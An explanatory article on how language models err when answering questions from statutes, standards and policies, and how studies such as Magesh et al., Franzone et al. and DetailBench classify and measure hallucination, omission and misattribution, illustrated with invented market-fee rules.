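# How language models go wrong when answering from regulations and policies, and how the errors are measured

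## Why answering from a rule set is hard for a language model

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People now ask these models questions they once asked an official or a lawyer, such as what the income limit is for a public benefit, when a tax return is due, or whether an employer owes paid leave. The answers are in a rule set, which is a body of binding or official text such as a statute, a technical standard, a drug label or a clinical guideline. In *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that a service they sell in China, which answers questions about government notices and fee schedules, had reached about 100,000 calls per workday by April 2026.

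A model answering from a rule set may state a rule falsely, leave out a condition that decides the case, or credit a correct statement to a source that does not support it. The false statement is usually called a hallucination, which Alansari and Luqman (2025) define in *Large Language Models Hallucination* as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Models hallucinate in every subject, but with rule text the error is easier to make and harder to notice.

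### What sets rule text apart

A figure set by a rule can be right in one place and wrong in another, unlike the capital of Saudi Arabia, which is Riyadh whoever asks. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) treats correctness as a relation between an answer and four coordinates: the quantity in question, the jurisdiction, the date and the legal definition in use. Its example is Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose limits vary by state. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's July 2025 income standard for parents. That figure was Iowa's standard at the time, Oklahoma's own in 2018, and Oklahoma's in 2022 under another convention for counting income. Checking only that the figure appears in an official document would therefore not catch the error.

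A paraphrase can also change a rule by swapping a single word. In a technical standard, "shall" marks a duty and "should" a recommendation, but a sentence can read equally well with either. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) describes a reviewing system in which a program first extracts every sentence containing such an expression, using a list that runs from "shall not" and "must" to "in principle" and "when necessary". The verb alone may not show whether a rule is mandatory. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which tests whether coding agents obey the written policies of software projects, annotators read the whole section before labelling a rule "must" or "should". They labelled a rule "must" if, for instance, it was a condition for accepting a contribution. Statutes can raise the same problem.

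Exceptions are even harder, because they are often far from the rule they limit. Suppose one section of a statute grants paid leave to all employees and another, forty pages later, exempts firms with fewer than ten. A reader who stops at the first section will wrongly conclude that a firm of eight must grant paid leave. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic, because adding a true premise can cancel a conclusion that used to follow. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) handles this by storing exceptions as separate rules that link other rules together, alongside rules for whether an article applies and whether a situation complies with it.

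Asking a model to watch for exceptions is only a partial solution. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) describes a system for US health-privacy rules that instructs the model to report an "except" or "unless" only when the cited rule itself contains one. This should discourage the model from inventing exceptions, but a real exception in another section has to reach the model some other way.

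A rule's meaning can also depend on definitions and cross-references. Article 65(5) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the chair of the European Data Protection Board to notify "the decision referred to in paragraph 1", and makes publication depend on another decision "referred to in paragraph 6". Understanding what the clause requires takes both of those paragraphs and the definition of "supervisory authority", which appears elsewhere. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), which uses this clause as an example, describes a tool that displays every definition of a term side by side, because some regulations redefine a term for a particular context.

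Rules also expire, and their replacements often keep the same article number. Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports an average of 5.69 versions per article across the whole code, with 94 for the article on exempt income. If a model answers a question about 2018 with "25%, under Article 219", the answer is wrong even though the article exists and a later version of it contains that rate.

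How much the version of a law matters depends on what the legislature changed. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested models on Thai legal questions and judged their answers against court decisions, gave models the sections a court had cited, either in their current wording or as they stood at the relevant time. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the rule at issue, the average score was 0.45 points lower with the current text (answers that agreed with the court averaged about five). On 331 questions where only the phrasing had changed, the current text did not lower the score. The models cited the right sections with both texts, so a correct section number did not show that a model had used the right version of the rule.

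Jurisdictions cause a similar confusion because neighbours regulate the same things in much the same words but with different numbers. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models twice for three Medicaid limits in each of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, 153 items in all. The models had no documents to consult and ran at minimal reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong answer both times, matching another state's current limit, on 25 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For example, New York's 405% was given as New Mexico's limit for infants. The counts rise to 47 and 37 if they include every wrong answer that equals some other state's limit, because many of the matches are also the state's own figures from an earlier year or under another convention. A match also does not prove that the model took its number from the other state. *CrossLex*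 (2026) tests for this confusion deliberately, using 55 legal issues under Chinese, Californian and German law and wrong options that include confusion between jurisdictions.

Some sources outrank others. A statute prevails over the agency notice that implements it, and a supreme court can overrule its own earlier decision without changing the text of the old opinion. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) shows the legal research tool Lexis+ AI relying on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in Chinese administrative documents, where national, provincial and municipal bodies issue notices with near-identical titles. A passage that looks like the answer may not mention who issued the document, whether it is still in force or whom it covers.

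### Three ways of asking

In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question and answers from what it learned in training. That may be enough to give the year of a famous case. For an obscure one, Magesh and colleagues note, the model can produce a realistic-sounding year that may or may not be accurate. The model also cannot have learned about amendments made after its training ended.

A user can instead put whole documents into the model's input along with the question. For a single drug label or a short statute, this is probably simplest, and there is no search step that could miss the relevant passage. But the user has to know which document applies, which is often the hard part. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models made poorer use of evidence in the middle of a long input. Their own collection holds about 73,000 documents, far too many to include with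 a question.

The remaining option is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. Designs vary, but the basic process has four steps:

1. Split the text. The software cuts each document into passages, either at a fixed length or, as Wang and colleagues do, along the document's own articles, so that no passage straddles two articles with different effective dates.
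2. Search. It converts every passage, and the question, into a list of numbers known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software fetches the passages closest to the question. Keyword search can do this job too.
3. Rank. It scores the candidates again, puts them in order and keeps the best few.
4. Write the answer. The model receives the question with the surviving passages and composes a reply, usually with citations.

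Steps 2 and 3 rely largely on similarity, which is a poor way to choose between the 2018 and 2022 versions of an article when they differ by one number. Cymbler and colleagues point out that the embeddings of successive versions are very close together. One response is to filter by date before searching. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests a system for German statutes that extracts the date from the question and then searches only the versions valid at that time. Wang and colleagues also filter by jurisdiction and type of applicant, but they acknowledge that if the software labels a document wrongly, the filter can remove the text that contains the answer.

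### Precision, recall and F1

Most comparisons of these methods rely on a few standard scores. Suppose that an allowance depends on ten conditions. A model lists eight conditions, of which six are genuine and two are not. Precision is the share of what the model listed that is right, so 6/8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of what it should have listed that it did list, 6/10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

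F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that gives only one of ten correct conditions, and no incorrect ones, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of these is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

Low recall is easy to overlook because everything in the answer may be correct. HAN's *Casus consumentenrecht*, a Dutch exercise on AI and consumer law, compared five draft court summonses with the 14 elements that the code of civil procedure requires. The best draft included six, a recall of 0.43. A judge can declare such an incomplete summons void.

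Published precision and recall figures cannot always be combined into an F1 score. Cymbler and colleagues report 98–99% precision and 83–93% recall for a program that links court decisions to versions of tax articles. They measured precision per link and recall per decision, so an F1 score calculated from these figures would be meaningless.

Somebody also has to decide which of the eight conditions are genuine. Experts can do this, but they are slow. A cheaper substitute is an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, for example whether a claim in an answer follows from the text of the rule. Another option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

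Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge. They gave it the question, the first 1,500 characters of the answer and a list of expected points, and the score was the proportion of those points the answer covered. This is a form of recall, so the formula by itself does not penalize a false statement added to a complete answer. On 200 questions their system averaged 97.7 out of 100, against 88.1 for Google's hosted retrieval service running Gemini 3.5 Flash. Besides the commercial interest, the two systems used different models and indexes, so we cannot tell from the gap how much the filtering contributed.

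Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method of training a model on pairs of answers to the same question. Developers mark one answer in each pair as preferred and adjust the model to favour answers like it.

### A wedding in Zwolle

On 19 April 2025 a couple married in the Dutch city of Zwolle, with a friend as registrar for the day. The Dutch Civil Code requires spouses to declare that they accept each other and will faithfully fulfil the legal duties of marriage. Arab News' *Dutch couple’s marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* reports that the friend pronounced them "not only husband and wife, but above all a team, a crazy couple", but his text left out the promise about legal duties.

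The District Court of Overijssel received the public prosecutor's petition that July and ruled on 5 January 2026, according to a Japanese translation of the judgment published by the law firm BUREN (2026). The court found that there was no marriage because the couple had not made the declaration in Article 1:67 of the Code (judgment quoted in AFP, 2026). It said it understood that the date mattered to them, but ordered the city to strike the marriage from its registry.

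ChatGPT's exact role is disputed. According to the ruling, the friend used it to write the speech. The couple deny this in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), saying he wrote the text himself and asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. The article does not include ChatGPT's reply, but he went ahead with a text that was not valid. In both accounts, he used ChatGPT for wording that the law prescribes, and the ceremony lacked a required declaration.

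A human check also failed. A guest asked the supervising municipal registrar whether the couple should repeat their vows at the cake-cutting, and the registrar said that all was well. The omission came to light only when a civil registry official listened to the recording. The couple heard about it three months after the wedding, when they were back from their honeymoon, and have since married again.

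## False statements, missing content and wrong attribution: how they are told apart

The wedding speech in Zwolle failed because it left something out. As far as the reports show, it contained no false statement of Dutch law and credited nothing to the wrong source, so a grader looking only for false statements and bad citations would have passed it. Researchers label errors differently, so whether a published error rate includes omissions depends on the labels its graders used.

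### Correct or not, then grounded or not

Magesh and colleagues, who tested commercial legal research tools in 2024, label each answer in two steps, starting with correctness. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question, and incorrect if it contains any false information. They count a response as a refusal if the tool declines to answer or says something irrelevant.

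The second step, groundedness, applies only to correct answers. An answer is grounded if it cites legal sources that support its key propositions. It is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support the proposition or does not apply, and ungrounded if a key proposition has no citation. For example, "yes" is the correct answer to whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. That answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on that question, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

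These labels combine into three verdicts:

- Accurate: correct and grounded.
- Hallucinated: incorrect, or correct but misgrounded.
- Incomplete: a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.

An ungrounded answer is judged less harshly than a misgrounded one because it makes no false claim about a source. Removing the citation to *Miranda* from the misgrounded answer would change the verdict from "hallucinated" to "incomplete" without making the answer more useful. A vendor could therefore lower its hallucination rate by suppressing doubtful citations. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool suppressed citations to overruled cases while still repeating what those cases said. If the repeated statement was wrong, the answer still counted as a hallucination.

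Graders are instructed to mark a whole answer incorrect if it contains a single false statement, even one that has no bearing on the question. This puts long answers at a disadvantage because, as Magesh and colleagues acknowledge, they contain more propositions that could be false. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. An answer is labeled ungrounded if even one proposition that matters to the question has no citation. If another proposition has a false citation, the answer gets the more serious label, misgrounded.

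Magesh and colleagues are much more lenient about missing content. Their graders originally had a separate label, "partially correct", for an answer that contains nothing false but leaves out relevant information or does not address the substance of the question. For example, if the question is whether Californian police must tell drivers why they have stopped them, an answer that says they generally must, without mentioning the California law that requires it, is partially correct. Magesh and colleagues merged this label into "correct" before their analysis, so their accuracy rates are an upper limit on the share of answers that were both right and complete.

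The label "incomplete" covers only answers without citations and refusals to answer. An answer that cites the right statute but leaves out the exception that decides the case is "accurate" if everything it does say is true. The graders marked answers incorrect for an omission on only ten questions, which asked for a citation in the format of the *Bluebook*, the standard US guide to legal citation. On those questions, a missing court or year made the answer incorrect.

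Sometimes an omission makes the rest of the answer false. Lexis+ AI wrote that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised sleeping and camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. It did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case. Magesh and colleagues count this as a hallucination, which is reasonable because a reader would believe that the law was in force. Answers are harder to classify when every sentence is true but something the reader needs is missing.

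### Four labels instead of two

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, give missing content a label of its own. They wanted to train models that score other models' answers, and began with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they gave several models a set of passages to answer from. An LLM judge then labelled the answers in up to four ways, with a separate call for each label:

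- Answer behaviour: did the model attempt an answer, abstain, or produce something unusable, such as garbled text? An answer that complains of insufficient documents but then gives a conclusion anyway counts as an attempt.
- Faithfulness: do the supplied passages support the answer? It can be fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted.
- Correctness: does the answer reach the same bottom line as a reference answer?
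- Completeness: does it contain the essential rule, condition, exception or qualification needed to justify the conclusion?

Only attempted answers get the last three labels. For faithfulness, an answer is unsupported if the passages do not support its main conclusion, even if they support the surrounding detail. It is partially supported if only a secondary claim lacks support.

In one example from the judge's instructions, the reference answer is that an appeal is allowed, but only if it is filed within thirty days. The reply "Yes, an appeal is allowed" is incomplete, but it is less clear whether it is correct. Its bottom line matches the reference, which suggests "correct". However, the judge must also mark an answer incorrect if it "materially changes the legal conclusion", and omitting the deadline arguably does that. Separate labels for correctness and completeness make omissions visible,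 but the judge still has to decide when an omission has changed the conclusion.

None of the four labels covers citations. The judge is told to check whether the passages support the answer's claims about the law, but not whether the answer cites the right passage. Misattribution, which Magesh and colleagues treat as a form of hallucination, can therefore go unrecorded.

### Support in law and support in the supplied text

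In computer science, "grounded" usually means that an answer is faithful to the documents the model received, even if they were the wrong ones. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a legal sense, for an answer that rests on the law governing the question. If the search step fetches a Texas statute for a question about Ohio, and the model reports the statute accurately, the answer is faithful. In the legal sense it is misgrounded at best, and it is incorrect if the two states have different rules.

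Conversely, a model may receive useless passages, ignore them and give the right rule from memory. That answer is correct but unfaithful, and a user who checks it against the passages will find nothing to confirm it.

General surveys of hallucination make much the same distinction. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. He calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the input, as when a summary says US regulators rejected an Ebola vaccine that the article says they approved. His definition of intrinsic hallucination can also include leaving out crucial details of a document, so some omissions would count as hallucinations.

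Groundedness and faithfulness suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether to buy a research tool needs to know whether its answers rest on good law, regardless of whether the search step or the model causes the bad ones. Someone trying to improve the model needs to separate those two causes, and measuring faithfulness helps to isolate the model's errors. Faithfulness is also easier to judge, because the grader needs only the answer and the passages, while judging groundedness in the legal sense requires knowing what the law is. Magesh and colleagues label a citation to an overruled case misgrounded, but they concede that groundedness may be a matter of degree, because such a citation can still give a lawyer somewhere to start.

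A source can also fail to support a statement, either by contradicting it or by not addressing it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) compares single claims with the court decision cited for them and labels each claim supported, refuted or not found. For example, US courts now review abortion laws under the lenient "rational basis" test. If an answer says this but cites *Casey*, the overruled decision that set a stricter test, the claim is refuted. If it cites *Miranda*, the claim is not found. "Misgrounded" covers both cases, but the distinction is useful for building automatic checkers because the models tested had more trouble detecting missing support than contradictions. The labels do not show whether the claim is true or whether the decision is still good law.

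### What "hallucination-free" promised

Vendors of legal research tools used a narrower definition, at least in some of their marketing. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, explained in a statement printed by Legal Dive that "linked" means a user can review the reference through a hyperlink. On this reading, LexisNexis mainly promises that the cited document exists and that the link opens it. LexisNexis' *How Lexis+ AI delivers hallucination-free linked legal citations* adds that the company is not promising perfection.

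Thomson Reuters was less consistent in how it defined "hallucination". According to Magesh and colleagues, one of its executives seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined it in a press release as answers that sound plausible but are completely false. LawSites' *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) notes that the researchers' own definition is broader than some people would use, because it includes citations of real sources that are irrelevant or that contradict the answer.

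The narrow definition, which counts only invented documents, has two advantages. Software can check whether a document exists, and the definition covers the invented cases that led to sanctions against a New York lawyer in 2023. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could satisfy this definition by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question.

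When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real Virginia case that a different judge had written. In another answer, the tool relied on the overruled abortion standard from *Casey* and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. To find the mistake, a user would have had to open the link, read the decision and know that the Supreme Court later overruled *Casey*. An invented case is easier to catch, because a search for it finds nothing.

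These answers date from spring 2024, and the products have changed since, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study. The marketing has also changed a little. In May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) wrote of reducing the risk of hallucination and of citations that are real, verifiable and linked to primary sources.

### Three meanings of missing information

An invented rule makes the remaining distinctions easier to see. Suppose that section 12 of a town's market regulations reads as follows:

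> A stallholder whose annual turnover is below €20,000 is exempt from the market fee if the stallholder registers by 31 January. This exemption does not apply to a stallholder who sells alcohol.

The rule has a threshold, a condition and an exception. In early January, a stallholder asks: "My stall turns over €15,000 a year. Can I be exempt from the market fee?" A good answer is: "Yes. Your turnover is below the €20,000 limit, so you are exempt if you register by 31 January and do not sell alcohol (section 12)."

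An omission is information missing from the answer, as when the model is given section 12 but does not mention the alcohol exception. The remedy is to add the exception. To detect an omission, a grader needs to know what the answer should have contained.

The documents given to the model can instead lack the answer. If the search step returns the sections on waste collection and parking but not section 12, the model has no basis for an answer. It should abstain, and preferably say which document it lacks. Franzone and colleagues create this situation by removing the passage that answers the question, along with others on the same topic. They then prefer an abstention to any attempt at an answer, even a fluent one, but prefer an attempt when the passage is present.

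Magesh and colleagues normally count a refusal as incomplete, whether or not the tool had the necessary documents. This affects the results for Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers and often gave no proper answer. Magesh and colleagues attribute this to its limited library. They make an exception for questions with a false premise. One example is a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. No such case exists, so a tool that reports finding none is correct.

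Finally, information can be missing from the question. The stallholder has not said whether she sells alcohol. Section 12 is clear and the model has all of it, but it cannot find out what she sells by searching the regulations. The model can give a conditional answer, as the good answer does, or ask her.

In one of the examples that Franzone and colleagues give their judge, the reference answer is "Yes, if the claimant files within thirty days", and the vague reply "It depends on the facts" is marked incorrect. The reply is true, but it doesn't tell the claimant which facts matter. Neither scheme has a label for a response that asks the user a question. Graders following the written definitions would probably call it a refusal or an abstention, which seems harsh if the question was a good one.

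A reply such as "there is not enough information" could mean that information is missing from the documents or from the question. The stallholder needs to know whether to find another document or just say what she sells.

### Six answers to one question

The six answers below are also invented, and each has one main defect. For five of them, the model received the current section 12 and section 21, which is about waste collection. For the answer based on a repealed version, it instead received last year's section 12, which set the limit at €12,000 but was otherwise the same. The verdicts are based on each team's written definitions.

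| Defect | Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Franzone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rule | "Yes. The limit is €30,000, and you must register by 31 January and not sell alcohol (section 12)." | Incorrect → hallucinated | Attempted, contradicted, correct, complete |
| Dropped exception | "Yes, you can be. The limit is €20,000, and you must register by 31 January (section 12)." | Correct, grounded → accurate | Attempted, fully supported, correct, incomplete |
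| Wrong source | The good answer, but citing section 21 | Correct, misgrounded → hallucinated | Attempted, fully supported, correct, complete |
| No source | The good answer without a citation | Correct, ungrounded → incomplete | Attempted, fully supported, correct, complete |
| Repealed version | "No. The limit is €12,000 (section 12)." | Incorrect → hallucinated | Attempted, fully supported, incorrect, incomplete |
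| Refusal | "The documents do not contain enough information to answer." | Refusal → incomplete | Abstained, no further labels |

No answer gets the top rating under both schemes. Only the answer that leaves out the exception is rated "accurate", and a stallholder who sells cider could rely on it and end up owing the fee. Franzone and colleagues call an answer ideal if it is attempted, fully supported, correct and complete. Two answers here meet that definition, the one that cites the rule on waste collection and the one that cites nothing.

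The answer with the false limit is "incorrect" in one column and "correct" in the other because the two studies define the word differently. For Magesh and colleagues, a correct answer contains nothing false. For Franzone and colleagues, a correct answer reaches the right conclusion, which this one does because €15,000 is below both €20,000 and €30,000. Their scheme records the error under faithfulness instead, since the answer contradicts section 12. A strict judge might also call the answer incomplete because it never gives the real limit. The "correctness" rates from the two studies should not be compared with each other.

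The answer from the repealed version shows the opposite pattern, since it is fully supported but incorrect. This combination suggests that the model read its documents properly but received the wrong ones. If it had received the current text and still answered €12,000, the answer would be labelled contradicted and incorrect, and the model would probably be the cause. Magesh and colleagues give no groundedness label to incorrect answers, so they would label the answer "hallucinated" in both cases. To find the cause of an error, they had to compare the answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved.

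The judge used by Franzone and colleagues could reach different verdicts on the answer citing section 21, depending on how it interprets its instructions. It could treat the section number as a separate claim and mark the answer partially supported. The instructions do not tell it to do this, though, and the rest of the answer follows from the supplied text.

The verdict on the dropped exception is the most sensitive to small changes in the answer or the question. The answer says that the stallholder "can be" exempt, which is true. If it had said "Everyone below the limit who registers is exempt", it would have been false, and so incorrect for Magesh and colleagues. If she had mentioned in her question that she sells cider, the right answer would have been no, and "yes" would have been incorrect under both schemes.

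*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts omitting an exception as a separate type of hallucination, but only if the exception decides the outcome. The benchmark tests agents, which are models that search and use tools over several steps, on questions of Chinese law. Omitting an exception is one of the 19 types of error it lists about the law or its application. Another is inventing a source, such as Article 1300 of the Chinese Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. Misapplying a real source is a separate type.

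The list has so many types of error that few answers avoid them all. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when an agent's final answer was right, an LLM judge found at least one of these errors in its work 68% of the time, averaged across the systems tested. This figure doesn't show how common the errors are in ordinary use. Of the closed-ended questions, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on every attempt, and the judge read all of the agent's working as well as its answer.

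None of the six answers about the market fee contains a hallucination if the term means a citation to something that does not exist, since sections 12 and 21 are both real within the example. Under the definition of Magesh and colleagues, three of the six are hallucinated. Under Zhou and colleagues' list of legal errors, the count would be three or four, depending on whether the judge thinks the alcohol exception is decisive for someone who has not said what she sells.

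## Small changes to thresholds, scope and conditions

In the market-fee example, the answer that gave the turnover limit as €30,000 got only that figure wrong. The deadline, exception and section number were all correct. A single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show how close it came or which part failed. In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) split each rule into details and check them one at a time, using a benchmark they call DetailBench.

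### Five details in a rule

Liu and colleagues describe a rule by its threshold, the unit of that threshold, its scope (who or what it covers), its obligation level (mandatory or advisory) and the condition that triggers it. Each detail can go wrong while the rest of the rule stays intact:

| Detail | Rule | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | at most 70 MPa | at most 75 MPa |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar |
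| Scope | stationary storage | all storage systems |
| Obligation level | operators shall hold a certificate | operators should hold a certificate |
| Condition | when pressure is above 50 MPa | (left out) |

All the faulty versions sound like real rules, but their effects differ. A megapascal (MPa) is ten bar, so the unit error cuts the permitted pressure to a tenth. Dropping the condition extends the duty to low-pressure facilities, while changing "shall" to "should" makes it optional for high-pressure ones.

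Scope and condition are hard to separate in practice, although Liu and colleagues call the five types mutually exclusive because each concerns a different detail. For example, "when pressure is above 50 MPa" looks like a condition, but it means much the same as "for facilities above 50 MPa", which looks like a scope.

### The Detail Error Rate

The Detail Error Rate (DER) is the share of details that the model gets wrong:

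DER = (1/K) × Σᵢ Σₖ 1[d̂ᵢₖ ≠ d*ᵢₖ]

Here d*ᵢₖ is the k-th correct detail for question i, d̂ᵢₖ is the model's version of it, and K is the total number of correct details across all questions. The bracket equals 1 if the model's version differs from the correct detail and 0 if they match.

Suppose a town has two more market rules. Food stalls shall keep chilled food at or below 5 °C while the market is open, and generators on corner pitches should be no louder than 60 decibels after 8 p.m. That makes ten details. A model gives the temperature as 8 °C and leaves out "after 8 p.m.", but gets everything else right. It makes one threshold error and one condition error, so its DER is 2/10, or 0.20.

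Numbers and units match if they are identical after the software puts them in a standard format. For the other three details, the software removes capitals and punctuation and calculates an F1 score over the words. If the correct phrase is "stationary storage" and the model writes "all storage systems", the shared word is half of the correct phrase and a third of the model's, so F1 is 0.40. A score of at least 0.8 counts as a match, and a person checks any score between 0.7 and 0.9.

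This misses some of the errors it is meant to catch. If the correct condition is "when the tank is pressurised" and the model writes "when the tank is not pressurised", the answer contains all five correct words and one extra. F1 is 0.91, so the reversed condition passes without review. A one-word swap, such as "should" for "shall", also passes if the phrase has at least eleven words, but not if the annotators recorded only the verb.

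Correct answers can also be marked wrong. "For facilities above 50 MPa" scores only 0.44 against "when pressure > 50 MPa", which is too low to qualify for a human check. The definition of a unit error excludes correctly converted values, but the matching rules have no such exception. Read literally, they would count 700 bar as two errors against a limit of 70 MPa, one for the number and one for the unit, even though the two pressures are equal.

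Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, had twelve models answer 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and scored the same answers in two ways. The models scored between 75% and 90% with string matching that allowed some variation in wording, and between 87% and 95% with an LLM judge. The rankings also differed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro tenth by string matching and first according to the judge. The judge made mistakes too, so the gap isn't an exact count of the correct answers that string matching rejected, but a DER could plausibly be several points off because strict matching rejects some correct answers.

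### The documents

DetailBench uses 172 real documents: 65 Chinese national standards on hydrogen, 31 parts of the US Code of Federal Regulations and 76 EU regulations. Liu and colleagues generated another 150 synthetic documents from templates to add training data and balance the types of error. They combined documents and questions in many ways, and kept the test documents out of the training data.

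Three experts marked the correct details and whether each scenario complied with the rules. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 on compliance and 0.76 on the details. Both figures are respectable, though the experts sometimes disagreed about the details. The paper reports the same two numbers for a separate exercise in which three experts rated 200 model outputs, which is either a coincidence or a mistake. For the synthetic documents, a program wrote the annotations and people checked a sample.

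The Chinese standards have a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues could not get the full text of all of them, so they reconstructed some from public metadata and clause structures. They describe the reconstructed standards as a subset of the 65 in one passage, but another passage seems to include them all. A worked example in the paper cites "GB/T 24499-2023" as an environmental standard, but GB/T 24499 is a list of definitions dated 2009, according to H2tools' *Technology glossary for gaseous hydrogen, hydrogen energy and hydrogen energy system*. The example also cites "GB/T 29729-2023", but the edition in force from April 2023 is GB/T 29729-2022, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Essential requirements for the safety of hydrogen systems* (2022).

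A reconstructed standard may be nearly as good as a real one for testing whether a model copies a rule faithfully, since the model should report whatever text it received. However, the reconstruction may be tidier than the real text, and it is not evidence of what Chinese law requires, so readers would need to look up the 70 MPa limit in these examples before treating it as an actual Chinese limit.

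### Results without added training

Liu and colleagues built DetailBench mainly to develop a training method, DetailDPO, but they also tested models as released. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, got 28% of the details wrong (a DER of 0.28). The rate was 0.34 for units, 0.30 for thresholds, 0.27 for obligation levels, 0.26 for conditions and 0.24 for scope.

Units and thresholds had the worst scores, which is a little surprising because copying "70 MPa" looks easier than restating a condition. The scoring could explain part of the difference, since it allows no deviation in a number but accepts an imperfect phrase.

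Larger models did better. Qwen2.5-14B had a DER of 0.22 and Qwen2.5-72B had 0.14, close to GPT-4o at 0.16 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.18. Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.31, was slightly worse than the small Qwen model. All of these models date from 2024, so the numbers probably overstate the errors of current models.

The error rate also rose with the length of the input. Qwen2.5-7B's DER was 0.22 with 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 0.29 with 16,000 to 32,000, and 0.36 with 32,000 to 64,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on details decays faster than overall performance, but that depends on the measure used. The share of correct details fell from 0.78 to 0.64 and the share of correct compliance judgments fell from 0.71 to 0.58, so both lost about 18% of their starting value. Errors did increase faster for details, by 64% compared with 45% for compliance judgments.

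Length may not be the only cause either. The shortest inputs contained one to three documents and the longest eight to fifteen, so the longest gave the model many more similar rules to confuse. Liu and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B's maximum input as 32,000 tokens, and every input in the longest group was at or above that limit, but they don't explain how they fitted the text in. If the software cut off the end, some of the errors would be about rules that the model never saw. Giving the same model only five passages found by keyword search reduced its overall DER from 0.28 to 0.23, which is consistent with surplus text doing some harm.

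The longest group is also the smallest, with 266 of the 2,000 test items. Each question can produce up to five items, one per error type, and the paper uses "samples" and "pairs" loosely, so the 266 items might come from only about 54 questions.

### A limit copied from the question

In the paper's main example, a hydrogen storage facility operates at 75.0 MPa. It has leak detection and an emergency shutdown system, but its operators have only basic safety training. The model has to decide whether the facility complies with three standards, which amount to about 2,000 tokens of rules inside 25,000 tokens of text. One limits storage pressure to 70.0 MPa, and another requires certified operators at facilities above 50 MPa.

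Without added training, the model answered that pressure "must not exceed 75.0 MPa". Liu and colleagues conclude that the model copied the facility's own pressure into the rule. The facility in the example is about 7% over the real limit but exactly meets the false one, so a reader who trusted the answer would think the facility complied on pressure. Any user who describes their situation in numbers could run into this error, and missing it is serious because the false rule tends to permit whatever the user is already doing.

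*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found similar behaviour with a different kind of question. It measures how far a number supplied in advance shifts the estimates of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The number had no effect on answers to general-knowledge questions, but when the questions were about invented quantities, which the model could not know, its answers almost repeated the number. In the hydrogen case the right limit was in the text, but a model that failed to find it might likewise copy the number in the question. Asking again about a facility at 80 MPa would help to settle this, because if the stated limit moved to 80, the model would be copying.

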